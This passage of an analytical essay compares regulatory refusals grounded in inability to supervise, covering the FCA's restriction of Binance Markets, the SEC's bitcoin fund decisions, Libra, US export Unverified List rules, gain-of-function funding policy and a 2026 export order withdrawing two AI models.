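### What the FCA asked and what Binance answered

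Binance got its British investment licence by buying a firm that already had one. The FCA had licensed a small investment company called EddieUK in 2018, and in May 2020 it approved the company's sale to Binance, about a month after receiving notice of the plan. The company became Binance Markets Limited and kept its permissions. In June 2020 it applied for registration as a cryptoasset business under the money-laundering rules, because it planned to open a British crypto exchange.

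While the FCA was considering that application, it noticed that binance.com, the group's global website, appeared to offer crypto derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of a cryptocurrency. The FCA had banned their sale to ordinary British customers in October 2020, but nothing seemed to stop those customers from buying them on the site. The FCA put the exchange's daily trading volume in June 2021 at between $11 billion and $38 billion, not counting derivatives.

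On 15 April 2021 the FCA sent Binance Markets a formal request for information under the money-laundering rules. The firm replied three weeks later. On 17 May the FCA sent a second request under its general power to demand information from licensed firms, and received a reply after eight days. The requests overlapped, and the FCA's notice of 25 June sets out the replies:

| What the FCA asked | Reply to the first request | Reply to the second request |
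|---|---|---|
| The names and functions of all companies in the group | Partly refused as irrelevant to the UK firm | Not supplied; the company behind binance.com still had no name |
| Which companies UK customers deal with on binance.com | Refused: the site operates from abroad, and those companies have no part in the UK firm's business | Unsure which products were on offer to whom; no company named for some transactions |
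| The legal status of Binance Stock Tokens, a product on the exchange | Not clarified; the firm sent an investor document | Additional information supplied |

The FCA's complaint about the Stock Tokens is the weakest of the three, since the firm supplied more information the second time and the FCA did not explain in the notice what was still missing. The first two are much stronger. After two formal requests, a licensed British firm had not told its regulator which company ran its group's main website.

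The FCA inferred from these replies that it was "not likely to receive adequate information" in future from Binance Markets or the companies closely linked to it. Without that information, it could not tell whether the firm was following the rules or how it might affect consumers. It added that the group's complex structure and geographical spread appeared to be hindering the flow of reliable information. It therefore concluded that the firm was failing, or was likely to fail, the Effective Supervision condition. Two poor replies in six weeks are a small sample for predicting a firm's behaviour, but the firm gave the second after it knew what the FCA objected to, and in response to a request it was legally obliged to answer.

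### Were the questions irrelevant?

Binance Markets argued that questions about the wider group were not "appropriate, or in any way relevant" to its application. It was a separate company with no customers for regulated services, and it said the companies trading through binance.com were not involved in its business. It also pointed out that the website operated from abroad, outside the territory that the money-laundering rules covered.

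The territorial argument has some force against the first request, because a regulator should not be able to use one small local company to examine everything its owners do abroad. But the second request did not depend on the money-laundering rules, and Parliament had already made group questions relevant to a licence. The condition requires the FCA to consider whether membership of a group is likely to prevent effective supervision, which the FCA cannot do without knowing what is in the group. Binance's founder was the ultimate owner of every company in the group, including Binance Markets.

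A more basic problem with the reply is that the firm was asking the FCA to accept that the rest of the group had nothing to do with it, while withholding the information the FCA needed to check. This claim might well have been true in May 2021, when the firm was doing no regulated business. But the firm had told the FCA that it would offer regulated services once it had decided on a business plan, so it could hardly promise that the group would have no part in them. Regulators had already faced this problem with BCCI, when each looked at its own part of the bank and assumed that the trouble was somewhere else.

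The staff of Binance Markets may not have known some of the answers, and the FCA allowed for this by describing one failure as "refusal and/or inability". This makes little difference to the decision, because a local firm that cannot get basic facts from its parent is no easier to supervise than one that withholds them.

### What the FCA ordered

The FCA barred Binance Markets from any regulated activity without its prior written consent, with immediate effect. By 30 June the firm had to remove its advertising, put a prominent notice on binance.com saying it had no permission to do regulated business in the UK, and confirm in writing that it had done both. It also had to preserve all records relating to UK consumers and keep them in the UK, where the FCA could get them promptly. This requirement helps a supervisor reconstruct events afterwards. In the 1992 exchange over BCCI, Gordon Brown,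 then in opposition, complained that the bank had been able to fly its records to the Middle East by charter plane.

The FCA had two grounds besides supervision for restricting Binance Markets. The first was that the firm had not used its licence for twelve months, which the law makes a sufficient reason on its own. Binance Markets admitted that it had carried on no regulated activity since the sale in May 2020, and by 23 June 2021 it had not sent the FCA even a draft of its final business plan. The second ground was consumer protection. The case therefore does not show that the FCA would have acted on the supervision ground alone.

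The decision was also easy because the firm had no product in use, so a false refusal was barely possible. The FCA still thought it urgent to stop a dormant firm before hearing its objections, probably because a licence reassures customers and is therefore valuable even to a firm that isn't using it. In 2020 the FCA had already been concerned that the firm's advertising might wrongly suggest it had approval to offer cryptoassets, and the firm had corrected the advertising.

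### The exchange stayed open

British customers could keep using binance.com. The FCA made Binance display a notice saying that customers' arrangements with the site had not changed, because unregulated activities did not need a British licence. Binance also announced that the UK firm offered nothing through the website and had not yet launched its business, and a spokesman told Fortune (2021) that the FCA had restricted the firm's permissions but not removed them.

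The FCA's action therefore stopped only an inactive part of the group, and the part that worried the FCA kept operating. Any approver whose authority covers only some of the ways people can get a product will have this problem. Refusing a licence does not give the approver any more supervision over people who get the product another way, and it may encourage an applicant to try one of those ways.

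Binance soon had another link to a British firm. A group company called Bifinity agreed to lend $36 million to Eqonex, whose subsidiary Digivault was already on the FCA's register of cryptoasset businesses. In *Recent statements by Binance and Eqonex Limited*, the FCA acknowledged that people or companies in the Binance group might now be beneficial owners of Digivault, and that it had lacked the power to assess them before the deal. It could still suspend or cancel Digivault's registration if it found them unfit. This deal was public, unlike BCCI's alleged secret purchases in America, but in both cases a regulator that had refused a group then had to deal with it as the possible owner of a firm it had already approved. The FCA did have the power to vet the purchase of EddieUK in 2020, and it would have been better to get the answers then.

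### What the guilty plea does not prove

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in the United States to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and violating sanctions. It agreed to pay more than $4 billion and to accept an independent monitor with far more access to the group than the FCA had asked for in 2021. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and stepped down as chief executive.

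Whether the FCA was right in June 2021 depends on the reasons it had then, which would have been just as good or bad had Binance turned out to be honest. The FCA did not have the evidence behind the American guilty plea two years later, and did not claim to. The American case was also about the global exchange and American law, not the British firm's licence.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose 5% of firms are hiding serious wrongdoing, and 60% of those refuse to answer a regulator's questions, compared with 10% of honest firms, which may have privacy worries or cautious lawyers. Out of 1,000 firms, 30 guilty ones and 95 honest ones will refuse. A refusal then raises the chance of wrongdoing from 5% to 24%, which is a good reason to investigate further, but about three-quarters of the firms that refuse are still honest. The regulator's case for withholding a licence is that it cannot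 tell the guilty firms from the honest ones, so it does not need to believe that a particular firm is guilty.

The famous cases are also a biased sample. A directive is informally named after BCCI because the bank was a fraud, but few people remember the secretive banks that regulators turned away and that would have done no harm.

### An obstacle the firm could remove

Supervising BCCI properly would have meant reorganising the bank, as the Luxembourg authority proposed in 1985. Much of what the FCA wanted from Binance was simpler, because somebody in the group must have known which company ran the website and which companies took British customers' orders. Binance could have removed at least this obstacle by handing over that information, just as an AI vendor could hand over logs it is withholding. The refusal is therefore fair to an honest firm, which loses its licence only for as long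 as it chooses to withhold the information.

That depends on the regulator asking for a reasonable amount and stopping when it gets it. British law provides some protection, because the FCA can demand only information that it reasonably requires, and the firm had 28 days to take the matter to an independent tribunal. The FCA's notice listed the unanswered questions, but none of its five requirements was to answer them, and the FCA did not promise to lift the restrictions if the firm did. The restrictions stayed in place even though the FCA said, when it published the notice in August 2021, that Binance Markets had complied with every requirement (CoinDesk, 2021). In its later statement about Eqonex, the FCA said only that its concerns would remain until "outstanding issues are addressed".

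Binance at least had the answers within its own group, but the companies that wanted to sell bitcoin funds in the United States needed cooperation from markets they did not control.

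## Bitcoin funds and Libra: financial products held back for lack of oversight

For years, Americans could buy bitcoin online, but they could not use a stock exchange to buy shares in a fund that held it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, turned down more than 20 proposals for such funds between 2018 and March 2023, by the count of its then chair, Gensler (2024). Its main reason, which hardly changed, was that the exchanges hoping to list the funds could not show that they would get the trading records needed to catch someone manipulating the price of bitcoin.

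A spot bitcoin fund holds bitcoin itself, while a bitcoin futures fund holds contracts to buy or sell bitcoin at a set price on a later date. Before listing a new kind of fund, a stock exchange generally has to file a rule change with the SEC and show that its rules are "designed to prevent fraudulent and manipulative acts and practices". The SEC must refuse the change if it cannot find that the rules meet this standard. It does not have to show that anyone has manipulated the market or that investors will lose money.

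### How trading records expose a manipulator

Suppose a bitcoin fund values its holdings at the price in a 4 p.m. auction on one bitcoin exchange. A trader buys $50 million of the fund's shares, bids the auction price up by 2%, and sells the shares for a gain of $1 million. The trader then loses $200,000 reselling the overpriced bitcoin. The stock exchange has a record of a customer selling shares at a profit, and the bitcoin exchange has a record of a customer making a large purchase at a high price. Neither record looks suspicious until someone compares the two and finds that the customer is the same.

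A surveillance-sharing agreement lets the stock exchange make that comparison. The SEC's *Order Setting Aside Action by Delegated Authority* (2018) states that such an agreement must cover trading, clearing (the settling of trades) and customer identity. Each market must be able to get this information, and no law or practice may prevent the market from sharing it. Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, is a poor substitute because it identifies people only by pseudonymous addresses, so one person with a thousand addresses looks like a thousand people. It also does not distinguish a trade from a payment for groceries.

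Most bitcoin trading took place abroad, on exchanges with little or no regulation, and a manipulator could trade there. The SEC thought a regulated futures market might solve this problem because of arbitrage, in which traders profit from price differences between markets. If somebody pushes up the price of bitcoin on a foreign exchange, other traders will sell bitcoin there and buy the cheaper futures, which pulls the price back down. To succeed, the manipulator would have to push up futures prices as well, and the futures market's operator knows who its customers are. The stock exchange could therefore supervise the fund through one regulated market.

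This works only if the futures market is large enough. The SEC therefore required an agreement with a regulated market "of significant size", unless the exchange could show that some other protection was sufficient. A market counted as significant if a manipulator would probably have to trade there to succeed, and if trading in the fund was unlikely to be the main influence on prices there. The second condition excluded markets whose prices merely followed the fund's, because they could not serve as a check on it.

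Every commodity fund the SEC had approved by then held a metal (gold, silver, platinum, palladium or copper) that had a significant, regulated futures market.

### The Winklevoss refusals

In June 2016 the exchange BZX asked to list the Winklevoss Bitcoin Trust. SEC staff refused in March 2017. When the SEC refused another bitcoin fund that spring, it explained that the significant bitcoin markets were unregulated, so the exchange "would currently be unable to enter into" the kind of agreement that earlier funds had. BZX asked the commissioners to review the staff's decision, and on 26 July 2018 they also refused the fund.

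BZX had a surveillance-sharing agreement with a bitcoin exchange, Gemini, whose owner was also the fund's custodian and an affiliate of its sponsor. New York State supervised Gemini, but the SEC found no evidence that the state reviewed its trading rules or examined its trading operations. Gemini was also small. One commenter put its share of worldwide bitcoin trading at 0.07%. Others gave higher figures, but the SEC still thought the fund might drive prices on Gemini.

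Regulated bitcoin futures had existed only since December 2017, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and a rival launched them. In February 2018 the open contracts on both exchanges were worth about $94 million, compared with about $170 billion for crude oil futures on the CME.

The SEC said that it was not judging bitcoin's value as an investment and that it could reconsider if the futures market grew. But it did not tell BZX how large the market would have to be, and it said that even a market of significant size would not guarantee approval.

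One commissioner, Hester Peirce, argued in *Dissent of Commissioner Hester M. Peirce to Release No. 34-83723* (2018) that the proposal already met the legal standard. According to Moreno's summary in *SEC Rejects Proposal to List Bitcoin-Based ETP on Regulated Exchange*, she thought the other commissioners had concentrated on the faults of the bitcoin market and neglected BZX's own ability to detect fraud. In her view, many existing commodity funds would be in danger if the SEC applied the same standard to all of them. She also thought the refusal left investors less protected, and wrote, "I reject the role of gatekeeper of innovation" (quoted in Crowdfund Insider).

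The SEC accepted that a listed fund might make owning bitcoin cheaper and less risky, but said these benefits could not make up for failing the fraud-prevention requirement. The FDA had more freedom with natalizumab because it could weigh the drug's benefits against the risk of brain infection.

Peirce's point about investor protection is serious, because refusing the fund did not stop anyone from buying bitcoin. Commenters reminded the SEC that the alternative was exchanges like Mt. Gox, which had closed after reported losses from hacking. But a listed fund would also attract people who would never have opened an account with a bitcoin exchange. Whether the refusal harmed investors overall depends on how many people it left to use exchanges and how many it kept out of bitcoin, and nobody knew either number.

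Moreno also complains of a "chicken and egg" problem, because the SEC was waiting for a regulated market to develop while keeping out a product that might have helped it develop. The market grew anyway, with trading in bitcoin futures rising from $737 million in December 2017 to $44.6 billion in December 2021. Those figures overstate the growth, because the futures launched partway through December 2017, but it was still very large.

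### The same surveillance, two different answers

According to Fortune's *Court sides with Grayscale in closely watched Bitcoin ETF case* (2023), the SEC had allowed bitcoin futures funds since 2021. In April and May 2022 it approved two more, from Teucrium and Valkyrie, after finding that their surveillance-sharing agreements with the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) passed the significant-market test. In June 2022 it refused to let NYSE Arca list the Grayscale Bitcoin Trust, which held bitcoin itself, although NYSE Arca had the same agreement with the CME.

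The Grayscale trust already existed and owned 3.4% of all bitcoin. Its shares traded outside the main exchanges. Because the trust could not continuously create and redeem shares as a listed fund can, they sold for as much as 30% less than the bitcoin behind them. Grayscale estimated that this was costing its investors more than $4 billion. The refusal therefore left investors with a worse version of the product, traded on markets that were not registered with the SEC.

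The SEC's own findings weaken its reason for treating the funds differently. Its reason was that a futures fund owns contracts that trade on the CME, so the CME can watch trading in exactly what the fund owns, while bitcoin itself does not trade there. But when the SEC approved the futures funds, it had found that the CME's surveillance would also detect the effects of manipulation by people trading elsewhere. If the CME can detect a distorted bitcoin price through its effect on futures, it can do so whichever fund the manipulator hopes to profit from.

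Grayscale sued, and on 29 August 2023 three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., unanimously ruled in its favour. Rao (2023), writing for the court in *Grayscale Investments, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, held that an agency must treat like cases alike or explain why it does not. Grayscale had shown that bitcoin and CME futures prices were 99.9% correlated. The SEC had not disputed that figure or explained why owning bitcoin instead of futures would make the CME any worse at detecting fraud.

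The SEC had also asked Grayscale for evidence on whether futures prices tend to move before bitcoin prices, since this might show whether a manipulator would need to trade futures. It described this question as "central" when it refused Grayscale, although it had called the same evidence "unnecessary" for the futures funds.

The SEC also worried that a $30 billion trust would overwhelm a futures market with $1.7 billion of open contracts. Rao pointed out that the trust owned no futures, so it could affect futures prices only by moving the price of bitcoin. That was unlikely, because nearly $7 billion had flowed into the trust over two years while the total value of bitcoin rose by $721 billion, about a hundred times as much.

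The court threw out the refusal as "arbitrary and capricious" but did not order the SEC to approve the fund, so the SEC could have refused again if it had found a better explanation. The court also did not decide whether the surveillance test was lawful. Grayscale had argued that the law requires rules designed to prevent fraud, and that sharing surveillance is only one way to do that.

Requiring consistency does not show which of two conflicting decisions was wrong. The SEC might have been too strict with Grayscale or too lenient with Teucrium, but it could not call the same supervision adequate in May and inadequate in June without explaining the difference. An approver who accepts one AI agent because of its activity logs, and then refuses a similar agent with the same logs, would also need to explain why.

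### What the correlation evidence changed

On 10 January 2024 the SEC approved 11 spot bitcoin funds, including Grayscale's. The SEC did not concede that the funds passed its old test, although Hunton's *SEC Approves 11 Bitcoin Spot ETFs* describes the approval as conceding defeat. The SEC still held in its *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of Proposed Rule Changes* (2024) that the CME futures market was not "of significant size" in relation to bitcoin. It approved the funds because the exchanges had shown that "other means" of preventing fraud were sufficient. Steptoe's *What Does the BTC ETP Approval Mean for the SEC's Regulatory Approach* points out that these other means still depended on the surveillance-sharing agreement with the CME.

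The SEC now had better evidence that bitcoin and futures prices move together. It criticised a 99.9% correlation that the crypto exchange Coinbase had submitted in support of Grayscale, which was probably the figure the court had relied on. Coinbase had apparently compared daily price levels over four months. Two prices that both trend upwards will be highly correlated even if they are unrelated. Comparing the changes in each price from one period to the next largely avoids this problem.

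The SEC did this for bitcoin on two exchanges, Coinbase and Kraken, and for CME futures, from March 2021 to October 2023. It also checked whether the relationship held in every three-month stretch. The lowest and highest results across the two exchanges were:

| Price changes measured every | Lowest correlation, whole period | Lowest in any three months | Highest in any three months |
|---|---|---|---|
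| Hour | 98.4% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Five minutes | 94.2% | 84.0% | 94.5% |
| Minute | 76.9% | 67.9% | 83.2% |

The SEC concluded that manipulation of bitcoin prices would probably affect CME futures prices too, so the CME's surveillance could help detect it. The hourly figures support this well, but the one-minute figures support it less strongly, and a distortion lasting only a few seconds might barely show in CME prices.

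A larger gap in the argument is that the CME could detect manipulation without knowing who did it. In 2018 the SEC wanted a market where the manipulator would have to trade, because that market could identify them, but in 2024 it accepted one where the manipulation would show up in prices. Somebody who trades only on a foreign bitcoin exchange may move the CME price without becoming a CME customer. Two of the stock exchanges had planned to get data from Coinbase as well, which might have helped with identification, but they dropped this from their final applications. The funds can therefore be observed better than the SEC once believed, but reconstructing what happened may still be hard.

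New evidence alone also seems unlikely to have changed the SEC's mind. The agency credited the "improved quality of the correlation analysis", but it had done much of that analysis itself, using data that anyone could get, some of it by subscription. It could have done a shorter version before refusing Grayscale in 2022. In his statement on the approvals, Gensler said that circumstances had changed and pointed to the court's ruling.

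The commissioners split three to two. Peirce voted for approval but complained that the SEC had wasted a decade, since it could have approved the funds years earlier by treating them like other commodity funds. Mark Uyeda also voted in favour but criticised the SEC for adopting a new test without properly explaining it. Caroline Crenshaw, who dissented along with Jaime Lizárraga, argued that the bitcoin market was still exposed to fraud and lacked adequate oversight, and that the correlation evidence did not show that the CME could protect investors. Although they voted differently, Uyeda and Crenshaw both doubted the reasoning that connected the evidence to the approval.

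### A standard that applicants can check for themselves

In 2025 the SEC replaced case-by-case review for many of these funds with published criteria. According to the law firm Croke Fairchild, an exchange can now certify for itself that a commodity or crypto fund qualifies, instead of waiting for a long SEC review. Surveillance is still part of the standard. For example, a fund can qualify if futures on its asset have traded for at least six months on a regulated market that shares surveillance with the stock exchange.

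Bitcoin futures met the six-month requirement in June 2018, a month before the commissioners refused the Winklevoss fund. The refusal may still have been right, because the SEC of 2025 was much friendlier to crypto and may have set a lower standard. But an exchange can easily check whether futures have traded for six months, whereas BZX had no way of knowing when a market had become "significant". The disadvantage is that a tiny futures market can also meet the requirement, even if no manipulator would ever need to trade there.

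The SEC still reviews some funds individually. Its *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) let Nasdaq list another bitcoin fund eight months after the exchange applied.

### Libra, which nobody formally refused

Facebook announced Libra in June 2019. It was to be a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value, backed by a reserve of bank deposits and government debt. Facebook had more than two billion users, so Libra could have quickly become an international means of payment.

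The G7 working group on stablecoins consisted of senior officials from the G7 central banks and three international financial bodies, according to A&O Shearman's *G7 Working Group Reports on the Impact of Global Stablecoins* (2019). In its October report, BIS's *Investigating the impact of global stablecoins* (2019), the group acknowledged that much of the world's population lacked access to financial services and that paying people in other countries was inefficient. But it held that no global stablecoin should start operating until its developers had dealt with the legal, regulatory and oversight risks.

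This put the burden of proof on the developers before anyone had used the coin. Besides supervision, governments worried about losing control over money, as the title of Finextra's *Global stablecoins pose monetary sovereignty risk* indicates. Even full access to Libra's records would not have removed that fear. The Block's *G7* (2019), a news report on a draft of the group's findings, quotes a warning that addressing the risks was "not necessarily a guarantee of regulatory approval".

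The warning was reasonable in itself, since a working group cannot promise licences on behalf of national regulators. The SEC had given a similar warning about bitcoin futures in 2018. But the SEC had a test, a record of approved funds to compare with, and a duty to publish a decision on each application. Libra's developers had a list of risks, but no single authority could tell them when they had done enough to address them.

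Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe had left the project by the time the report came out. In 2020 the remaining members added single-currency coins to the design, dropped a plan to open the network to anyone, and renamed the project Diem. They applied for a Swiss licence, then withdrew the application in 2021 and moved to the United States, where they planned to issue a dollar coin through a regulated bank. In January 2022 they sold the project's assets, saying that talks with federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead.

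Regulators may have been right to stop Libra. It could have become far larger than any bitcoin fund, and a failure after hundreds of millions of people had started using it would have been very hard to reverse. But outsiders cannot easily judge whether concerns about supervision were what finally stopped it, because no regulator published a reasoned decision. Grayscale got its refusal overturned in 14 months by comparing the SEC's written reasons with those the SEC had given for other funds. Diem had no written decision to challenge in court, and its developers could not tell whether another redesign would have been enough.

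## Dual-use exports and pathogen research: refusal where use cannot be checked

Foreign buyers of sensitive American equipment usually have a better idea of what will satisfy American regulators than Diem's developers did, because the US Commerce Department publishes a list of the buyers it has been unable to check and removes those that later pass. The equipment is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. A fermenter that grows vaccines can also grow anthrax, and the shipping papers look the same either way, so someone has to visit the buyer to find out how it uses the equipment.

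### What an end-use check can find

An end-use check is a visit by American officials to a foreign buyer. It can take place before the Commerce Department grants a licence or after the goods have shipped, according to the law firm Cooley's *US Commerce Department Adds 33 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2022). An early visit can show whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible use for the goods, while a later one can show whether the goods arrived and what the buyer is doing with them.

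*Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the checks, gives three examples of how a check can fail. The buyer may not be at the address on the export papers or may not answer the telephone. The buyer's government may ignore a request for a check or refuse to schedule a visit. Or the inspectors may get in but find that the buyer cannot produce the goods or any documents showing what happened to them.

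The bureau can put a buyer on the Unverified List if goods have vanished or if a ministry has not answered a letter. Missing goods are some evidence that the buyer passed them on to somebody else, which export officials call diversion, but a ministry's failure to reply is hardly evidence about the buyer at all. The bureau uses this list when it may not know enough to justify the harsher Entity List. Adding a company to that list requires specific facts that give officials reasonable cause to believe it is acting against American security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

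A buyer on the Unverified List can still get American goods, but exporters can no longer use licence exceptions, which let some controlled goods go abroad without a licence. They must also get a statement from the buyer before shipping goods that need no licence, and file an electronic record of every physical shipment. For a buyer on the Entity List, exporters need a licence for whatever its entry specifies, and the entry may include a policy of refusing licences. One official decides whether to remove a buyer from the Unverified List. A committee from several departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but can remove it only unanimously, so a mistaken listing is harder to undo.

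The checks are better at detecting misuse than at correcting it. If inspectors find an American laser in a missile factory, they cannot take it back, though the bureau can stop the next shipment and the supply of spare parts.

### Sixty days, then sixty more

The bureau linked the two lists on 7 October 2022, when it changed its rules and issued a memorandum on governments that block checks. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* sets out the timetable. If officials cannot complete a check within 60 days of requesting it, the bureau starts the process of adding the buyer to the Unverified List. If the buyer's government prevents the check for another 60 days, the bureau starts the process of adding the buyer to the stricter Entity List. A company with no restrictions can therefore reach the Entity List a little over four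 months after the first request. For buyers already on the Unverified List, the second 60-day period started on 7 October and ended on 6 December.

The new rule allows this even when the company has done nothing wrong, because circumstances "outside of its own control" may still make it a significant risk. A Russian electronics firm, for example, cannot order its government to admit American inspectors, whereas Binance could have named the company behind its website.

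A blocked check is also weaker evidence of wrongdoing than Binance's silence was. In the made-up Binance example, a refusal raised the chance of wrongdoing from 5% to 24% because guilty firms were more likely to refuse. If a government blocks every check, guilty and honest firms are equally likely to go unchecked, and the chance stays at 5%. The chance would rise if the government blocked only the embarrassing visits, but the bureau may not know which the government is doing. An approver who refuses a firm after a blocked check is therefore doing so almost entirely because the firm can't be supervised.

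The first results came on 16 December 2022. According to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022), the bureau removed 27 organisations from the Unverified List, 26 in China and one in Pakistan, after verifying that they were legitimate. Eleven of the Chinese organisations had been on the list only since October. The bureau also moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List, including a branch of a state port company and a microelectronics firm. Exporters then needed a licence to send them anything covered by the export rules, and the bureau's policy was to refuse those licences.

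The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) gives the number of Chinese removals from the Unverified List as 25. The difference is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which came off that list and went onto the Entity List the same day, for reasons unrelated to blocked checks. Passing a check shows that a buyer is legitimate, but the United States may still not want to sell to it.

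Two of the companies that passed belong to WuXi Biologics, a Chinese group that develops and manufactures drugs for other companies. The bureau put both on the Unverified List in February 2022, along with 31 other organisations. WuXi Biologics (2022) attributed the listings to delays in verifying that the two subsidiaries had received certain American products. Inspectors checked the subsidiary in the city of Wuxi in June, but it stayed on the list for more than three months afterwards, until 7 October, as WuXi Biologics announced that month. The Shanghai subsidiary came off in December, ten months after its listing.

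The deadline's effect is hard to judge. Some checks, including the one in Wuxi, had gone ahead without it, and the bureau removed nine Chinese organisations on the day it announced the policy. But removing 26 more in ten weeks is a lot. That December a senior Commerce official, Alan Estevez, described a recent "change in attitude" at China's Ministry of Commerce, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Estevez was responsible for the policy and had an interest in crediting it, although the removals are on record. The co-operation had limits, since the bureau added 13 more organisations in China to the list a year later, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023).

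The nine Russian organisations are the clearest example so far of refusal without evidence of harm. The bureau cited the blocked checks and did not accuse any of the nine of misusing American goods. They are also an easy case, because the United States was already restricting exports to Russia over the war in Ukraine, and Russia had little reason to co-operate. The threat of refusal works by making companies press their government to co-operate. If the government won't, the companies cannot lift the refusal themselves.

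The policy has another fault that would be easy to fix. Akin Gump points out that the bureau did not explain how a company would learn whether it was on the Unverified List because of its government. A company that doesn't know this cannot tell whether the second 60 days have started.

### Research money and Executive Order 14292

The United States can also withhold money from work it cannot check. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order deals mainly with dangerous gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an infectious agent or toxin in ways that could make it more harmful, such as helping it spread or resist treatment. Scientists do these experiments to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines.

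The order directed officials to end federal funding for this research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in any other country "where there is not adequate oversight" to ensure that it meets American standards. It also directed them to end funding for other life-science research in those countries that could reasonably pose a threat. An agency does not have to show that a foreign laboratory has ever had an accident before ending its funding.

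Within the United States, the order suspended federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research at least until officials had written a new oversight policy. They were supposed to finish it within 120 days but took 441. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had to decide which projects to stop. Two days after the order, NIH asked researchers in its *Implementation Update* to look for potentially dangerous work among their own projects and find safe ways to halt it.

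Staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they decided did not meet it. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered a pause for the full list, according to an NIH post in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. By July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis, counted at least 22 related to the disease and reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

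The new policy, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. It treats the main kinds of research differently:

| Research | Federal funding | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function, anywhere | Banned | Danger |
| Possible dangerous gain-of-function | Allowed after an independent body reviews it to make sure it is not the dangerous kind | Doubt about what the experiment will produce |
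| Life sciences in a country of concern, or abroad by a person or institution of concern | Banned | Where or who the researchers are |
| Potentially threatening research in another country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after officials assess the threat and the institution's ability to provide oversight | Supervision |

The order had suspended such research at home until better oversight was ready, but the policy bans it permanently, on the ground that it should not happen "in any circumstance". The order had also called for an end to funding in poorly supervised countries, whereas the policy lets a good laboratory make up for a weak national regulator. This allowance is fairer than the export rule, under which a company suffers for its government's refusal, and it gives the laboratory a way to address the problem. It does not extend to countries of concern, however good their laboratories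 are.

The policy depends heavily on researchers reporting their own work. They must declare in writing whether a project meets the definitions, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project falls outside them. Even if it audits the full 25% at random, a false declaration has a three in four chance of not being checked that year. The main deterrent is the penalty, which can be the loss of current funding and up to five years without federal life-science money.

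### What the scientists objected to

In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology led a letter protesting that the suspended research was already heavily reviewed. If so, lack of supervision was a poor reason to stop it. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that an earlier review panel had examined only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. These accounts may both be right, since a project can go through many checks at its own laboratory and funding agency without any independent review.

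Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but other experts called its wording vague and overly broad. Lipsitch thought agencies could apply the finished policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease.

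CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safe facilities and training instead of banning research. But Segal also saw the policy as a step towards holding other countries to American standards. Most of these criticisms are about the definition of dangerous research and the halt to work in the United States. The idea that foreign laboratories should show they have proper oversight seems to have met less resistance.

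The delay itself harmed researchers. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, NIH said that everything it had flagged would stay paused until it had its own rules for applying the policy. Agencies had until mid-November to write theirs. Under the export policy, a missed deadline hurts the buyer, but here the officials missed the deadline and the researchers' work stayed paused.

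Under the order, federal agencies can refuse only federal money, and the policy's drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded research would take further legislation. A laboratory that loses its grant may therefore continue with private funding, much as binance.com continued to operate without a British licence.

### The withdrawal of two AI models

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order the AI company Anthropic to keep two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign nationals. Anthropic had limited the more advanced Mythos 5 to a small group of users because of fears about cybersecurity, and had just released Fable 5, a limited version of it. According to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic took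 both models offline.

The department's reason is not entirely clear. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the national security concerns. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, wrote that officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards against dangerous use. If that was the reason, officials had evidence of a particular danger, although a bypass does not show that anyone has misused a model.

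A ban on foreign users fits this reason badly, because a bypass works just as well for an American, so much of the danger would remain. The ban would make more sense if the worry was that nobody could check who was using the models or for what, but the reports do not give that as the reason. Perhaps the department simply used the power it had, and export law is about foreigners. On the public evidence, this was closer to a refusal over demonstrated danger than one over lack of supervision, so it is a weak precedent for refusing deployments because they cannot be supervised.

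The withdrawal lasted nineteen days. On 26 June the government let some American companies use Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Four days later the department lifted the controls after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The models were back online on 1 July.

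### Licensing without published criteria

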